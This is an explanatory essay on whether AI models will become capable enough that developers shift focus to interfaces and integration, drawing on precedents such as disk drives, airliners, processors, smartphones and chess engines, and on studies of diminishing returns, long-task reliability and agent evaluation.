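# Will AI models become smart enough that progress shifts to interfaces and integration?

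## What is the claim that AI will become smart enough?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write prose and code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks using other software. ChatGPT brought them to the general public in late 2022, and the companies that build them have since competed mainly by releasing more capable models. Some people expect models to become intelligent enough that a better one would hardly matter. They forecast that developers will then turn to improving interfaces and fitting AI into existing software and organisations.

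*When will language models be good enough?*, by the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026), is the clearest statement of the forecast so far. It gives the example of a request for a taco recipe. Current models answer it well, and the cook would probably not notice the difference if the answer came from a model that could solve open problems in mathematics. Plenty of work is less like answering a recipe request, and the forecast changes a good deal depending on how much of that work it includes.

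### The model and what surrounds it

A model by itself takes in text and outputs text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for developers, adds that it has no memory between calls and stops after one answer. The forecast is about a model's raw capability, or raw intelligence, which is what it can do before anyone builds a product around it. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given date. The developer of a closed model keeps the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and typically sells access by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run the model on their own machines.

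To get useful work out of a model, developers wrap it in a harness, also called a scaffold: software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. A coding model can only write that it wants to run a test. The harness runs the test, feeds the result back to the model and decides when to stop. Model and harness together make an agent, which works through many steps instead of giving a single reply. (Hugging Face prefers to keep "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, but acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is the more convenient one here.)

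Two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses differ, which makes the forecast harder to test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A jump in what agents can do therefore doesn't prove that the underlying model got smarter.

An interface is how a person gives a system work and sees, corrects and accepts the result. In an August 2024 article in AI as Normal Technology, *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor listed the interface as one of five obstacles to selling AI to consumers. In a chat window, a user who dislikes an answer can ask for another. An assistant that books flights is harder to design because its mistakes cost money but users don't want it to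 interrupt them at every step.

Integration means connecting a model to an organisation's data, software, permissions and ways of working. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-service agent that has to check who a customer is and then refund up to $100. The agent needs the customer records and the authority to pay. Without them, a more intelligent model might write a better reply, but it still couldn't issue the refund.

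### Enough for one job, for most buyers, or for everything

The sufficiency threshold is the level of capability above which a better model adds too little to be worth its cost. People who say that AI will be smart enough often don't say whether they mean smart enough for one job, for most buyers or for all uses. Evidence for one of these claims can be useless for another.

The one-job claim, the modest one, is that better models have stopped being worth paying for on some particular task. How abruptly that happens depends on the task. In *Are better models better?*, written in January 2025, the technology analyst Benedict Evans separates work where quality is a matter of degree, such as making a picture, from work where the answer is right or wrong. Evans asked ChatGPT how many elevator operators the United States had in 1980. The census figure is 21,982, and the model got it wrong even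 when given the right document. An answer somewhat more likely to be right was no use to Evans, because he would still have had to redo the work to check it. For a job like this, improvement is worth almost nothing until the model becomes reliable enough to trust. Reaching that point is worth a great deal, and further improvement is again worth almost nothing. For pictures, the benefit presumably tails off more slowly.

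If only the one-job claim is true, buyers will stop upgrading for jobs that models already do well enough, and will use the cheapest model that can do them. They will keep upgrading for everything else. Developers will keep building more capable models, and will also make smaller ones for the jobs that don't need more capability.

The most-buyers claim is that cheap models now exceed most buyers' reservation quality, the lowest model quality at which they will pay, and that anything better is worth little extra to them. M.G. Siegler (2026), in *The AI Overkill Era*, suggests that the main development may be users and businesses realising they do not need the best model for every task, rather than any slowdown at the frontier. Siegler concedes that this was always technically true, but says that costs have changed and that people who were indifferent to a faster model will be interested in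 a far cheaper one. The investor and writer Azeem Azhar makes the same point in Fast Company Middle East's *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived*: "You don’t need Nobel scientist intelligence to appeal a parking ticket." In November 2026, Chris Selland, in the Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?*, connected the claim to the business theory of disruptive innovation, in which overshooting means supplying more performance than mainstream customers can use or will pay for.

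If this claim is right, most demand would be for models some way behind the frontier, and frontier models would become a specialist product. Developers who wanted the mass market would then compete on price, interface and integration. Some would still train frontier models if the customers who still wanted them could pay for them.

An older model can be good enough for most requests without being good enough for most buyers. Suppose that nine in ten of every buyer's requests are easy and the tenth is too hard for the older model. That model is then good enough for 90% of requests but for none of the buyers. Siegler expects software to handle this by routing easy requests to a cheap model, perhaps on the user's own device, and hard ones to a frontier model. Most requests would then go to cheap models, but every buyer would still pay for the best one now and then. Whether AI is smart enough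 could therefore depend on whether we measure requests, customers or money spent.

The all-uses claim is much stronger. Above some level of capability, a better model would not be worth its cost to anyone, for any use. Buyers would then have no reason to upgrade, and developers would have no commercial reason to train more capable models, so they could put all their effort into cost, interface and integration.

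The one-job claim, that some level of model is smart enough for a given job, can be true of every job while the all-uses claim, that one level is enough for all of them, is false. Suppose the easiest job needs a level 1 model, the next a level 2 model, and so on without end. Every job then has a threshold, but no level is above all the thresholds. The same problem arises with a finite list of jobs if people keep adding harder ones. The all-uses claim therefore also requires that either the difficulty of useful work has a ceiling or the work above some level is worth less than the cost of a model that could do it.

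### Models that stop improving and improvements that stop mattering

The claim that AI will become smart enough is about demand, and it could come true while models are still improving rapidly. People often use the same name for a different forecast, about engineering, which is that models will stop improving because the methods that improved them run out.

Cal Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* belongs to the engineering debate, although people cite it in both debates. It summarises his August 2025 article for *The New Yorker*, written just after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception. Newport argues that the big gains up to GPT-4 came from pretraining, in which developers enlarge a model and the body of text it learns from. When this began to yield smaller gains, he says, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds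 of task. He compares this to souping up a car instead of building a more powerful one, and concludes that the products would improve only incrementally.

This forecast has held up poorly. Fast Company Middle East, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge and reasoning. But a remark the AI critic Gary Marcus made in Newport's piece is relevant to demand. He told Newport that few companies were calling the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024, despite their better benchmark scores. If he was right, some buyers were already gaining little from the improvements.

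The forecast that models will stall and the forecast that they will satisfy customers are hard to tell apart from the outside, since both lead developers towards products. A company whose models have stalled will work on the interface because it has no better model to sell, while a company whose customers are satisfied will do so because a better model wouldn't sell. The way to distinguish the two is to see whether buyers pay extra when a better model does appear.

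In the same month as Newport's article, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, limited the claim fairly clearly to ordinary conversation. "The models have already saturated the chat use case," Altman told reporters at a dinner, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), adding that they would not get much better at it. He also said that the models were still improving rapidly, but some of the coverage left this out. Crouse (2025), in *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6*, took the remark as an acknowledgement that chatbot capability may have plateaued. OpenAI's spending also suggests that it does not believe models are already smart enough for every use. Altman told the reporters that the company would be very profitable if it did not pay for training, but that it would always be training the next model.

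By the start of 2026, the emphasis had moved to how people use AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote of a "model overhang", meaning that models have abilities people haven't yet learned to use. He predicted that attention would shift during 2026 from single models to systems that coordinate several models and manage memory, access rights and tools, as reported in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, similarly said the company's goal for the year was to close the gap between what AI can do and how people use it, according to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*.

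This gap, usually called capability overhang, is weaker evidence for the forecast than it first appears, because people may use only a fraction of what today's models offer and still have good uses for a better one. Nadella argues for systems partly because models have "jagged edges", meaning they excel at some things and fail unexpectedly at others. That is a reason to think models are not yet smart enough. Both executives also had products to sell to the users they were describing.

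### Raffel's argument

Raffel's essay of July 2026 goes further than any of these by asking whether developers should keep scaling at all. It opens with the example of airliners, which did not keep getting faster. Developers improve models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power and data, and each further improvement costs a multiple of what the previous one did. Raffel cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training is rising about fivefold a year, and leaked documents that suggest OpenAI spends roughly $10 billion on training. Two more years at that rate would multiply this spending by 25. Raffel suggests that at some point the improvement will not justify the money or the energy.

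Altman had started from the same cost curve and reached the opposite conclusion. In his early 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the cost by a constant factor. Investment stays worthwhile only if the value of each step grows at least as fast. Altman asserted that it does, calling the value of intelligence "super-exponential", and so saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He gave no measurement of that value in the essay. Raffel doubts that it grows so fast, also without measuring it, and much of their disagreement is about this growth rate.

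Raffel looks at tasks where current models are already quite helpful and finds it hard to imagine groundbreaking benefits from more capability. Besides the taco recipe, Raffel cites a story from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a small visual bug in an application. Fable built a framework for running the application and taking screenshots of it, and eventually changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better, and that the extra capability mainly let the user be lazy.

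This example is less damaging than Raffel intends. Somebody would have had to choose and set up those tools for the weaker model. Willison did not have to, and people pay for software in large part to save effort. The example does show that a harness can sometimes substitute for intelligence if people do the work of setting it up first.

According to Raffel, many reports suggest that recent small open-weight models, in a good harness, approach the usefulness of the closed frontier models of late 2025 for coding, and run on modest consumer hardware. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, falling to an eighth after two years. Whatever level turns out to be enough should therefore take less and less computing power to reach. Users disagree about how capable small models have become. Max Weinbach, an analyst at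 Creative Strategies, told Fast Company Middle East that small open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 still break down on more demanding programming, even with an agent harness.

Raffel concludes, with a "perhaps", that developers would do better to shrink good-enough models than to scale further, and that users should put their effort into the systems around the models. The examples give good support to the claim that a model can be good enough for one job, and some support to the claim that models can be good enough for most buyers. But the advice to stop scaling holds only if the remaining uses, such as research mathematics or long programming projects, are worth less in total than the rising cost of serving them, which an example like a recipe cannot establish.

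The main opposing view is that people keep finding new uses for AI, so the threshold for "smart enough" rises as models improve. Azhar, quoted earlier on the parking ticket, also holds this view: cheap, adequate AI attracts new users, who form new habits and eventually want things that only frontier models can provide. *Just pick the smarter model*, by the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), argues that people misjudge even the tasks they already have. A team may think its problem is an occasional sign-up error when the database is overloaded or the system has been silently losing sign-ups. A model just capable enough to fix the error seems sufficient until a better one finds the underlying problem. On this view, people's satisfaction with today's models mostly reflects what they have thought to ask of them. Goedecke makes an exception for batch data processing and large mechanical rewrites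 of code.

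## What happened when earlier technologies became good enough?

The theory that the Christensen Institute applies to AI began with disk drives. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen asked why well-run manufacturers kept losing their markets to newcomers whose products were worse at first. Part of his answer was that engineers often improve a product faster than customers find uses for the improvement.

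### Disk drives and the two curves

Christensen draws two rising lines, one for the performance that suppliers offer and one for the performance that typical customers can use. If the first line rises faster, it eventually crosses the second, and the product then offers more performance than those customers can use. A smaller or simpler product that used to fall short later catches up with their needs too. Customers then have two adequate products and stop choosing between them by performance.

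In the 1980s, the storage in a mid-priced desktop computer grew by about 25% a year, while the capacity of 5.25-inch drives, then the usual desktop size, grew by about 50%. The ratio of capacity to need therefore rose by 20% a year (1.5/1.25 = 1.2). At those rates, a drive with a fraction f of the capacity customers need catches up after log(1/f) ÷ log(1.2) years. A drive with a quarter of the necessary capacity takes about seven and a half years, and one with an eighth takes less than four years longer.

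By 1988 the average 5.25-inch disk drive held nearly 300% more than mainstream desktop computers needed, and the smaller 3.5-inch drive had just become big enough for them. Sales of 3.5-inch drives went from under 1% of the desktop market in 1985 to 60% in 1989. Computer makers paid about 20% more per megabyte for the 3.5-inch drives because they wanted to build smaller computers. Christensen estimates from market prices that shrinking a drive by one cubic inch was worth $4.72 to buyers in 1986 and six cents in 1989. By then they had designed their machines around the 3.5-inch drives and had no use for even smaller ones. Drive manufacturers went on to compete on reliability and then on price, until some gross margins fell below 12%.

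Christensen takes a general order for these shifts from the consulting firm Windermere Associates, in which competition moves from functionality to reliability, then to convenience, and finally to price. Two of his examples resemble the forecast about AI because the winner had the better interface. Eli Lilly spent nearly $1 billion on a completely pure human insulin when animal insulin already had only ten impure parts per million, and then struggled to hold a 25% price premium. Novo, a much smaller Danish company, sold a pen that cut the time for an injection from a minute or two to under ten seconds, and easily held a 30% premium. In accounting software, Intuit made QuickBooks simple enough for business owners with no bookkeeping training and took 70% of the small-business market within two years.

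### How often products overshoot

Christensen and a later co-author, Michael Raynor, claimed that improvement "almost always outstrips" what customers can use. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on its own examples in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took 77 cases from Christensen's books, found at least one expert on each, and asked whether the history fitted four elements of the theory, without mentioning the theory itself until the end of each interview.

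The experts saw overshooting in only 17 of the 77 cases. Seven cases, including QuickBooks, fitted all four elements. King and Baatartogtokh had expected overshooting to be common in computing, but their experts thought it was infrequent there too. For example, when local computer networks became faster, customers found ways to use the extra bandwidth. For some needs, overshooting hardly made sense as an idea. One doctor asked, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" when discussing whether surgery had overshot before less invasive methods arrived.

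King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, points out that the 77 cases were not a random sample and favoured the theory, which makes 17 look like a poor score. But the experts were judging whether products exceeded what customers needed, which is narrower than whether they exceeded what customers would pay for. They didn't count hand-drawn animation as overshooting, because studios gave it up to save money. Those studios had still decided that the advantages of hand drawing weren't worth the money. So customers seem rarely to have more than they need, but they can still switch to something cheaper.

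### Airliners

Raffel's airliner example, borrowed from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski, is one such case. The Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, cruised at about 85% of the speed of sound. The New Daily (2025) gives the same figure for typical aircraft today and attributes the lack of change to the cost of fuel. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Fully loaded, it got about 16 passenger-miles per gallon of fuel, compared with 46 for the 747. Airlines took out options on more than 100 Concordes, but only Air France and British Airways went through with their orders.

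Noise was the other obstacle. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) arranged 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months to test public reaction, as BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) recounts. In 1973 the FAA effectively banned civil supersonic flight over land. In June 2026 it proposed repealing the ban and regulating noise instead of speed. The fuel problem would remain. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, still expects supersonic aircraft to emit more than three times as much carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre as ordinary ones.

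In the early 2000s, Boeing offered airlines a choice between a faster aircraft and one that cost less to run. The proposed Sonic Cruiser would have flown 15–20% faster than the 777 on a similar amount of fuel. The other design used the same technology to cut operating costs by 15–20% at normal speed. According to FlightGlobal, the faster aircraft excited airlines at first, but after the attacks of September 2001 they focused on costs and chose the second design. Boeing shelved the Sonic Cruiser in December 2002.

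Airliners stopped getting faster, and manufacturers worked on efficiency instead. The research organisation ICCT (2025) finds that the fuel new jets burn to carry a tonne one kilometre fell by 43% between 1970 and 2024, although progress has stalled since 2020. This looks more like Raffel's proposal to shrink good-enough models than like a turn to interfaces. Airliners also never became as fast as passengers could use, since most passengers would presumably choose to cross the Atlantic in half the time if the fare were the same. As with airliners, each further step in AI costs more than the last, but the airliner case supports the forecast only as long as the next step stays expensive.

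### Processors in personal computers

Computer processors kept getting faster for much longer. Intel's 286 chip of the early 1980s ran at around 10 million cycles a second, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004. Programs did not feel hundreds of times faster to users, because software used up much of the gain. The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained in 1995 that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster, an observation programmers now call Wirth's law.

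Storage followed the same pattern. Microsoft's Excel took up 1.2 megabytes of disk space in 1987 and 32 megabytes in 1995, according to Christensen. That is growth of about 50% a year, as fast as desktop drive capacity had grown in the 1980s. He reports a view in the industry that Microsoft, Intel and the drive makers were successfully creating demand for whatever their engineers could supply, and a suspicion that typical users needed far less. Both could be true, since a customer who has to run the new version needs the new computer even if the extra features aren't useful.

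Some of the extra power did go into things people wanted. One expert interviewed by King and Baatartogtokh said that computer companies often used more powerful chips to reach less experienced customers. Apple gave the first Macintosh, released in 1984, a powerful processor so it could run a graphical interface with windows and a mouse. The better interface therefore increased the demand for performance. The same could happen with AI. An assistant that works out what a vague request means and checks its own results is more convenient than one that needs careful instructions, but it probably needs a more capable model.

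Chip makers stopped racing to raise clock speeds because faster chips ran too hot. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, and twenty years later its fastest desktop chips ran at only about 6 gigahertz. Designers instead used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, improve graphics and extend battery life. Worldwide PC shipments also fell, from about 365 million in 2011 to about 260 million in 2017 by the research firm Gartner's count, partly because people were doing more on their phones and partly because an old PC was still adequate for office work. Demand for computing power kept growing elsewhere, above all in data centres.

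### Smartphones

Some limits on smartphone improvement come from the user. A denser screen is worth no more to someone who can't see the difference, even if it becomes cheaper to make. When Apple introduced a screen with 326 pixels per inch in 2010, Steve Jobs said the eye could make out only around 300 at a normal distance. Later iPhones settled at about 460. Sony began selling phones with about 800 pixels per inch in 2015, then returned to a lower resolution for its main model in 2024.

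People have also kept their phones longer. Americans replaced them about every two years in the mid-2010s and about every three years, or more, by the early 2020s. The market researcher IDC counted about 1.47 billion smartphones shipped worldwide in 2016 and 1.17 billion in 2023. Imperceptible improvements only partly explain the change, since American mobile operators had also stopped hiding the price of a new phone in the monthly bill, prices had gone up, and phones lasted longer. Manufacturers kept improving chips and cameras every year, but customers took up the improvements more slowly.

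Phones did not get cheaper when sales fell. Between its 2016 and 2023 financial years, Apple's revenue from iPhones rose from about $137 billion to about $201 billion, and its revenue from services, such as the app store, cloud storage and payments, rose from about $24 billion to $85 billion. Much of Apple's growth therefore came from services around the phone, which fits the forecast, but customers also kept paying high prices for the phone itself.

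Limits of perception matter for AI in conversation, where a reader may not be able to tell a good answer from a slightly better one. They matter less for a program that has to run or a proof that has to be correct, because the result can be judged without relying on the user's impression. Phone replacement cycles are also a poor guide to AI, because a new phone costs hundreds of dollars, while a software company can often switch models by changing a setting and repeating its tests. Customers who would not replace a phone for a small improvement might still switch models for one.

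### Chess engines

Chess computers kept improving after they became good enough to beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997. In 2009, a program called Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament against strong human players with 9½ points out of 10. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million, so the improvement came more from better software than from faster hardware.

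Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the best engines are rated above 3600. With that gap, Carlsen would be expected to score fewer than two points in a hundred games, though engines get their ratings mostly by playing one another and the two scales don't match exactly. Even so, the top engine of 2017 was far from perfect. That December, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, played 100 games against a version of the leading engine, Stockfish, and won 28 without losing any.

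Hardly any human player needs this extra strength. Engines kept improving anyway because the work costs little money and programmers enjoy the competition. Stockfish is free, and volunteers lend it computing time to test each proposed change over thousands of games. Meanwhile, other people built the interfaces, and neither group had to wait for the other. Chess websites now use engines to point out an amateur's mistakes, and broadcasters use them to show viewers who is winning.

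AI developers share some of chess engine developers' motives, including rivalry and scientific ambition, and they also have tests that show when one model beats another. But their costs are much higher. A company that spends billions of dollars on training needs customers or investors who want the result, and if they lose interest, volunteers can't take over. Chess also has a performance ceiling that most work lacks. The best engines nearly always draw with each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of engine tournaments have to choose lopsided openings to get decisive games.

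### Two ways in which AI differs

People who expect AI to escape overshooting often argue that it is general-purpose, so its uses multiply as it improves. Airliners, disk drives and chess engines offer little evidence about this because each does one thing. Processors are a better comparison, and for two decades their customers kept finding new uses for more power.

But some buyers stopped wanting more even when the technology was general-purpose. Office workers with adequate PCs stopped replacing them, while data centres bought all the computing power they could use. Smartphones can run almost any kind of program, yet a decade of faster chips didn't give most owners a reason to upgrade sooner. The precedents from general-purpose technologies are therefore mainly evidence against the claim that one level of AI will be enough for all uses, and they don't rule out most buyers having enough.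 The growth in uses for processors also wasn't automatic, because it depended on other companies writing the software, often years later.

A sharper difference is how fast costs fall. The 43% fall in fuel burn over 54 years works out to about 1% a year. Epoch AI, cited by Raffel, estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls by about 65% a year. If supersonic flight had become cheaper at that rate, airlines would have been using it for all their passengers within a few years of Concorde's first passenger service. A level of AI that isn't worth its cost today may be worth it quite soon, which considerably weakens the comparison with airliners.

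Falling costs also strengthen Christensen's argument. They let cheap models catch up with what most customers need, as 3.5-inch drives did on desktops, and they shorten the time in which a developer can charge extra for being ahead. But costs fall only for levels of performance that some model has already reached. Reaching a new level still costs more than reaching the last one did, so developers at the frontier could face Concorde's problem even while prices fall for everyone behind them.

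### Forecasting from a handful of cases

A forecaster can't derive a probability from these cases. The historian Jill Lepore, quoted in e-Literate, objected that Christensen's book consists of "handpicked case studies", and the same is true of any short list of airliners, processors, phones and chess engines. People remember the technologies that levelled off in a striking way. Even the count of 17 in 77 comes from a list that the theory's proponents drew up to illustrate it, so it doesn't measure how often overshooting happens across industry.

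The cases are more useful for working out what to look for. Buyers may pass up an improvement because they can't perceive it or because it is too expensive, and a lower price will win them back only in the second case. Sales figures alone may not distinguish the two. The price buyers pay for an extra unit of performance is more informative, but it can change quickly. The premium for a smaller disk drive almost disappeared in three years, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the 1986 price alone.

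One of Christensen's own predictions suggests caution about such forecasts. He and Joseph Bower predicted that 1.8-inch disk drives would displace the 2.5-inch drives in portable computers, as smaller drives had displaced larger ones before. An executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals disagreed, and they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". King and Baatartogtokh report that the executive was right and that nobody makes 1.8-inch drives any more. In his 1997 book, Christensen had attributed the slow start of the 1.8-inch drives to demand for storage in portable computers, which had begun to rise as fast as the larger drives improved.

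## When does a smarter model stop being worth its cost?

A better model is worth buying as long as the extra work it gets right is worth more than its extra cost. A company that charges per result can estimate the value of that work from its prices. Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, originally charged $0.99 for each conversation the agent resolved, according to the company's *General intelligence isn’t the bottleneck*. At that price, a model that resolves one more conversation in a hundred earns Fin about one cent more per conversation, so Fin should switch only if the new model adds less than that to the cost of running each conversation. The agent now handles 83% of Fin's own support requests without a person. For a customer with the same rate, a model that resolved every conversation would earn Fin only about 17 cents more per conversation.

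### A fixed set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, proves a general version of this limit. Suppose there is a fixed set of tasks, each with some probability of coming up, and a series of models numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The utility U(n) is the probability that model n solves a random task. The marginal gain from the next model is

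Δ(n) = U(n+1) − U(n).

If every model can solve every task the previous one solved, Δ(n) is the probability (or "measure") of the newly solved tasks. U never falls and never exceeds 1, so all the gains still to come add up to at most 1 − U(n). An endless series of gains can have a finite total only if the gains shrink towards zero. The proof doesn't depend on how the models work, and would apply equally to a person learning the job.

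The argument depends on the distribution of tasks staying the same. If people bring harder work to a better model, U can drop even though the model has improved. A support agent that resolves 95% of questions about passwords and opening hours might resolve only 60% once the company also lets it handle billing disputes. Majumdar leaves changing tasks to future work.

The theorem also gives no date or level for the ceiling. U could settle at 0.6 or at 0.999, and the gains don't have to shrink at every step, so a disappointing model could come just before a very good one. U also weights tasks by how often they come up, not by what they are worth. If the hardest 1% of a law firm's questions bring in half its fees, a model that solves only the other 99% misses half the value.

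Scores on a test with a maximum of 100% must eventually level off, even if models keep improving. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, fitted an S-shaped curve to models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. As the curve flattens near 95%, ten times as much computing adds only one or two percentage points. Shukla concludes that companies should work on deployment instead of waiting for better models, and criticises AI developers for confining such powerful systems to a text box. This may be good advice, but the flattening curve doesn't support it. A rise from 90% to 95% may also look small, but it halves the number of errors.

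### Two apparent ceilings

Fin reports that smarter models stopped improving its agent, which looks up relevant information and writes an answer from it. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0, and none of the later models Fin tried (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5) did better. Fin's chief AI officer compares choosing a model to hiring for a clothes shop, where a Nobel-winning physicist may be no better than an assistant with 20 years of experience.

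Fin gives no scores for the comparison, and it has an interest in this conclusion because it now has its own customer-service model, Apex. It had also built its product around Sonnet 4.0, which may have put the newer models at a disadvantage. Even if the result is accurate, there was still room to improve at the job. Fin took a strong open-weight model and trained it further on customer service, expecting to get a cheaper model, and found during training that it would also be better. That improvement came from specialised training rather than from more general intelligence.

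The other case is weaker. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated how faithfully ten AI products' answers to 62 questions matched answers written by experts. Eight of the ten products scored within 2.9 percentage points of each other, a difference too small to be statistically significant. This looks like evidence that people can no longer tell frontier models apart.

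But the eight were close together near the bottom of the scale, with answers that deviated from the experts' by 78–81%, where 0% is a perfect match. Raters who didn't know which product had written which answer put the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, far ahead, at 47% and 49%. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer could score badly if its emphasis differed from the reference, so it is unclear how well the ratings measure quality. If anything, the study suggests that users in early 2026 did notice differences between models.

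### Why small improvements matter on long tasks

Short tests can hide the value of a better model. Suppose a job has 100 steps, all of which have to go right, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the others. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job correctly 37% of the time (0.99^100). A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes it correctly 90% of the time. On a test of single steps, the second model would score only 0.9 percentage points higher.

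| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round. If p is the reliability per step, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

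For an even chance of success, H is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes tasks about ten times as long feasible. This is compatible with the argument from fixed tasks, because success rates on jobs of any given length still approach 100%. A model with 99.9% reliability can gain only 10 more percentage points on 100-step jobs, but 63 on 1,000-step jobs. The larger gain matters only if someone has 1,000-step jobs for the model to do.

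Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, yet the larger ones kept the total right for many more steps. Models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the text in front of them, and this was true of larger models too. "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer, did not have this problem. GPT-5 could complete 2,176 steps in one go with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

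The formula also leaves out error correction. A harness that caught and fixed nine in ten errors would raise reliability from 99% to 99.9%, just as a better model would.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, tests models on more realistic work. It measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert needs for it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were long enough. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still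 reported fast progress and growing difficulty in measuring it.

The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

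Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that in August 2025, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. With a constant error rate, its horizon at 80% would have been about 44 minutes, so its success fell off faster than this simple formula implies. The same formula would put its horizon at 99% success at two minutes. Newer models do far better, but the gap between what a model can usually do and what a buyer can rely on it to do is likely to remain large.

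### Capability and reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) measured this gap directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks covered general assistance (GAIA) and simulated airline customer service (τ-bench). They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately made the agents' tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Their reliability score averages how consistent an agent's results are, how well it copes with these disturbances and how well its confidence predicts its success.

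In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents ranged from about 17% to 80% in accuracy, but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability. On the GAIA benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

A nearly flat reliability score is less bad than it sounds. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score to leave out how often an agent is right, so newer models can do much more work correctly while their score hardly moves. Consistency, for example, is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, so an agent that fails every time gets full marks for it. The agent with 17% accuracy got 0.69 overall, though it is wrong too often to be useful.

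But the remaining failures are still hard to predict, and that costs money. Suppose an agent gets 80 tasks in 100 right. If it can flag the 20 it got wrong, a person only has to redo those; otherwise, someone has to check all 100. The Princeton tracker measures how well agents' stated confidence separates their successes from their failures, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent, at 80%, scored 0.54.

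A less capable model can be good enough for a job if a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants spread despite their errors because programmers review the code. A good interface lowers the required capability further by making mistakes easier to spot. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *New Paper*, their summary of the study, that accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern for unattended work where mistakes are serious. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

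They may be too pessimistic. They note that extending the current trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in about three years, although they don't find a straight line plausible. They also used only one harness for each set of tasks, and another might have caught more errors. Even so, their results give a buyer who wants to remove the human checker a reason to keep looking for a smarter model or a better harness.

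### How many more buyers does a better model attract?

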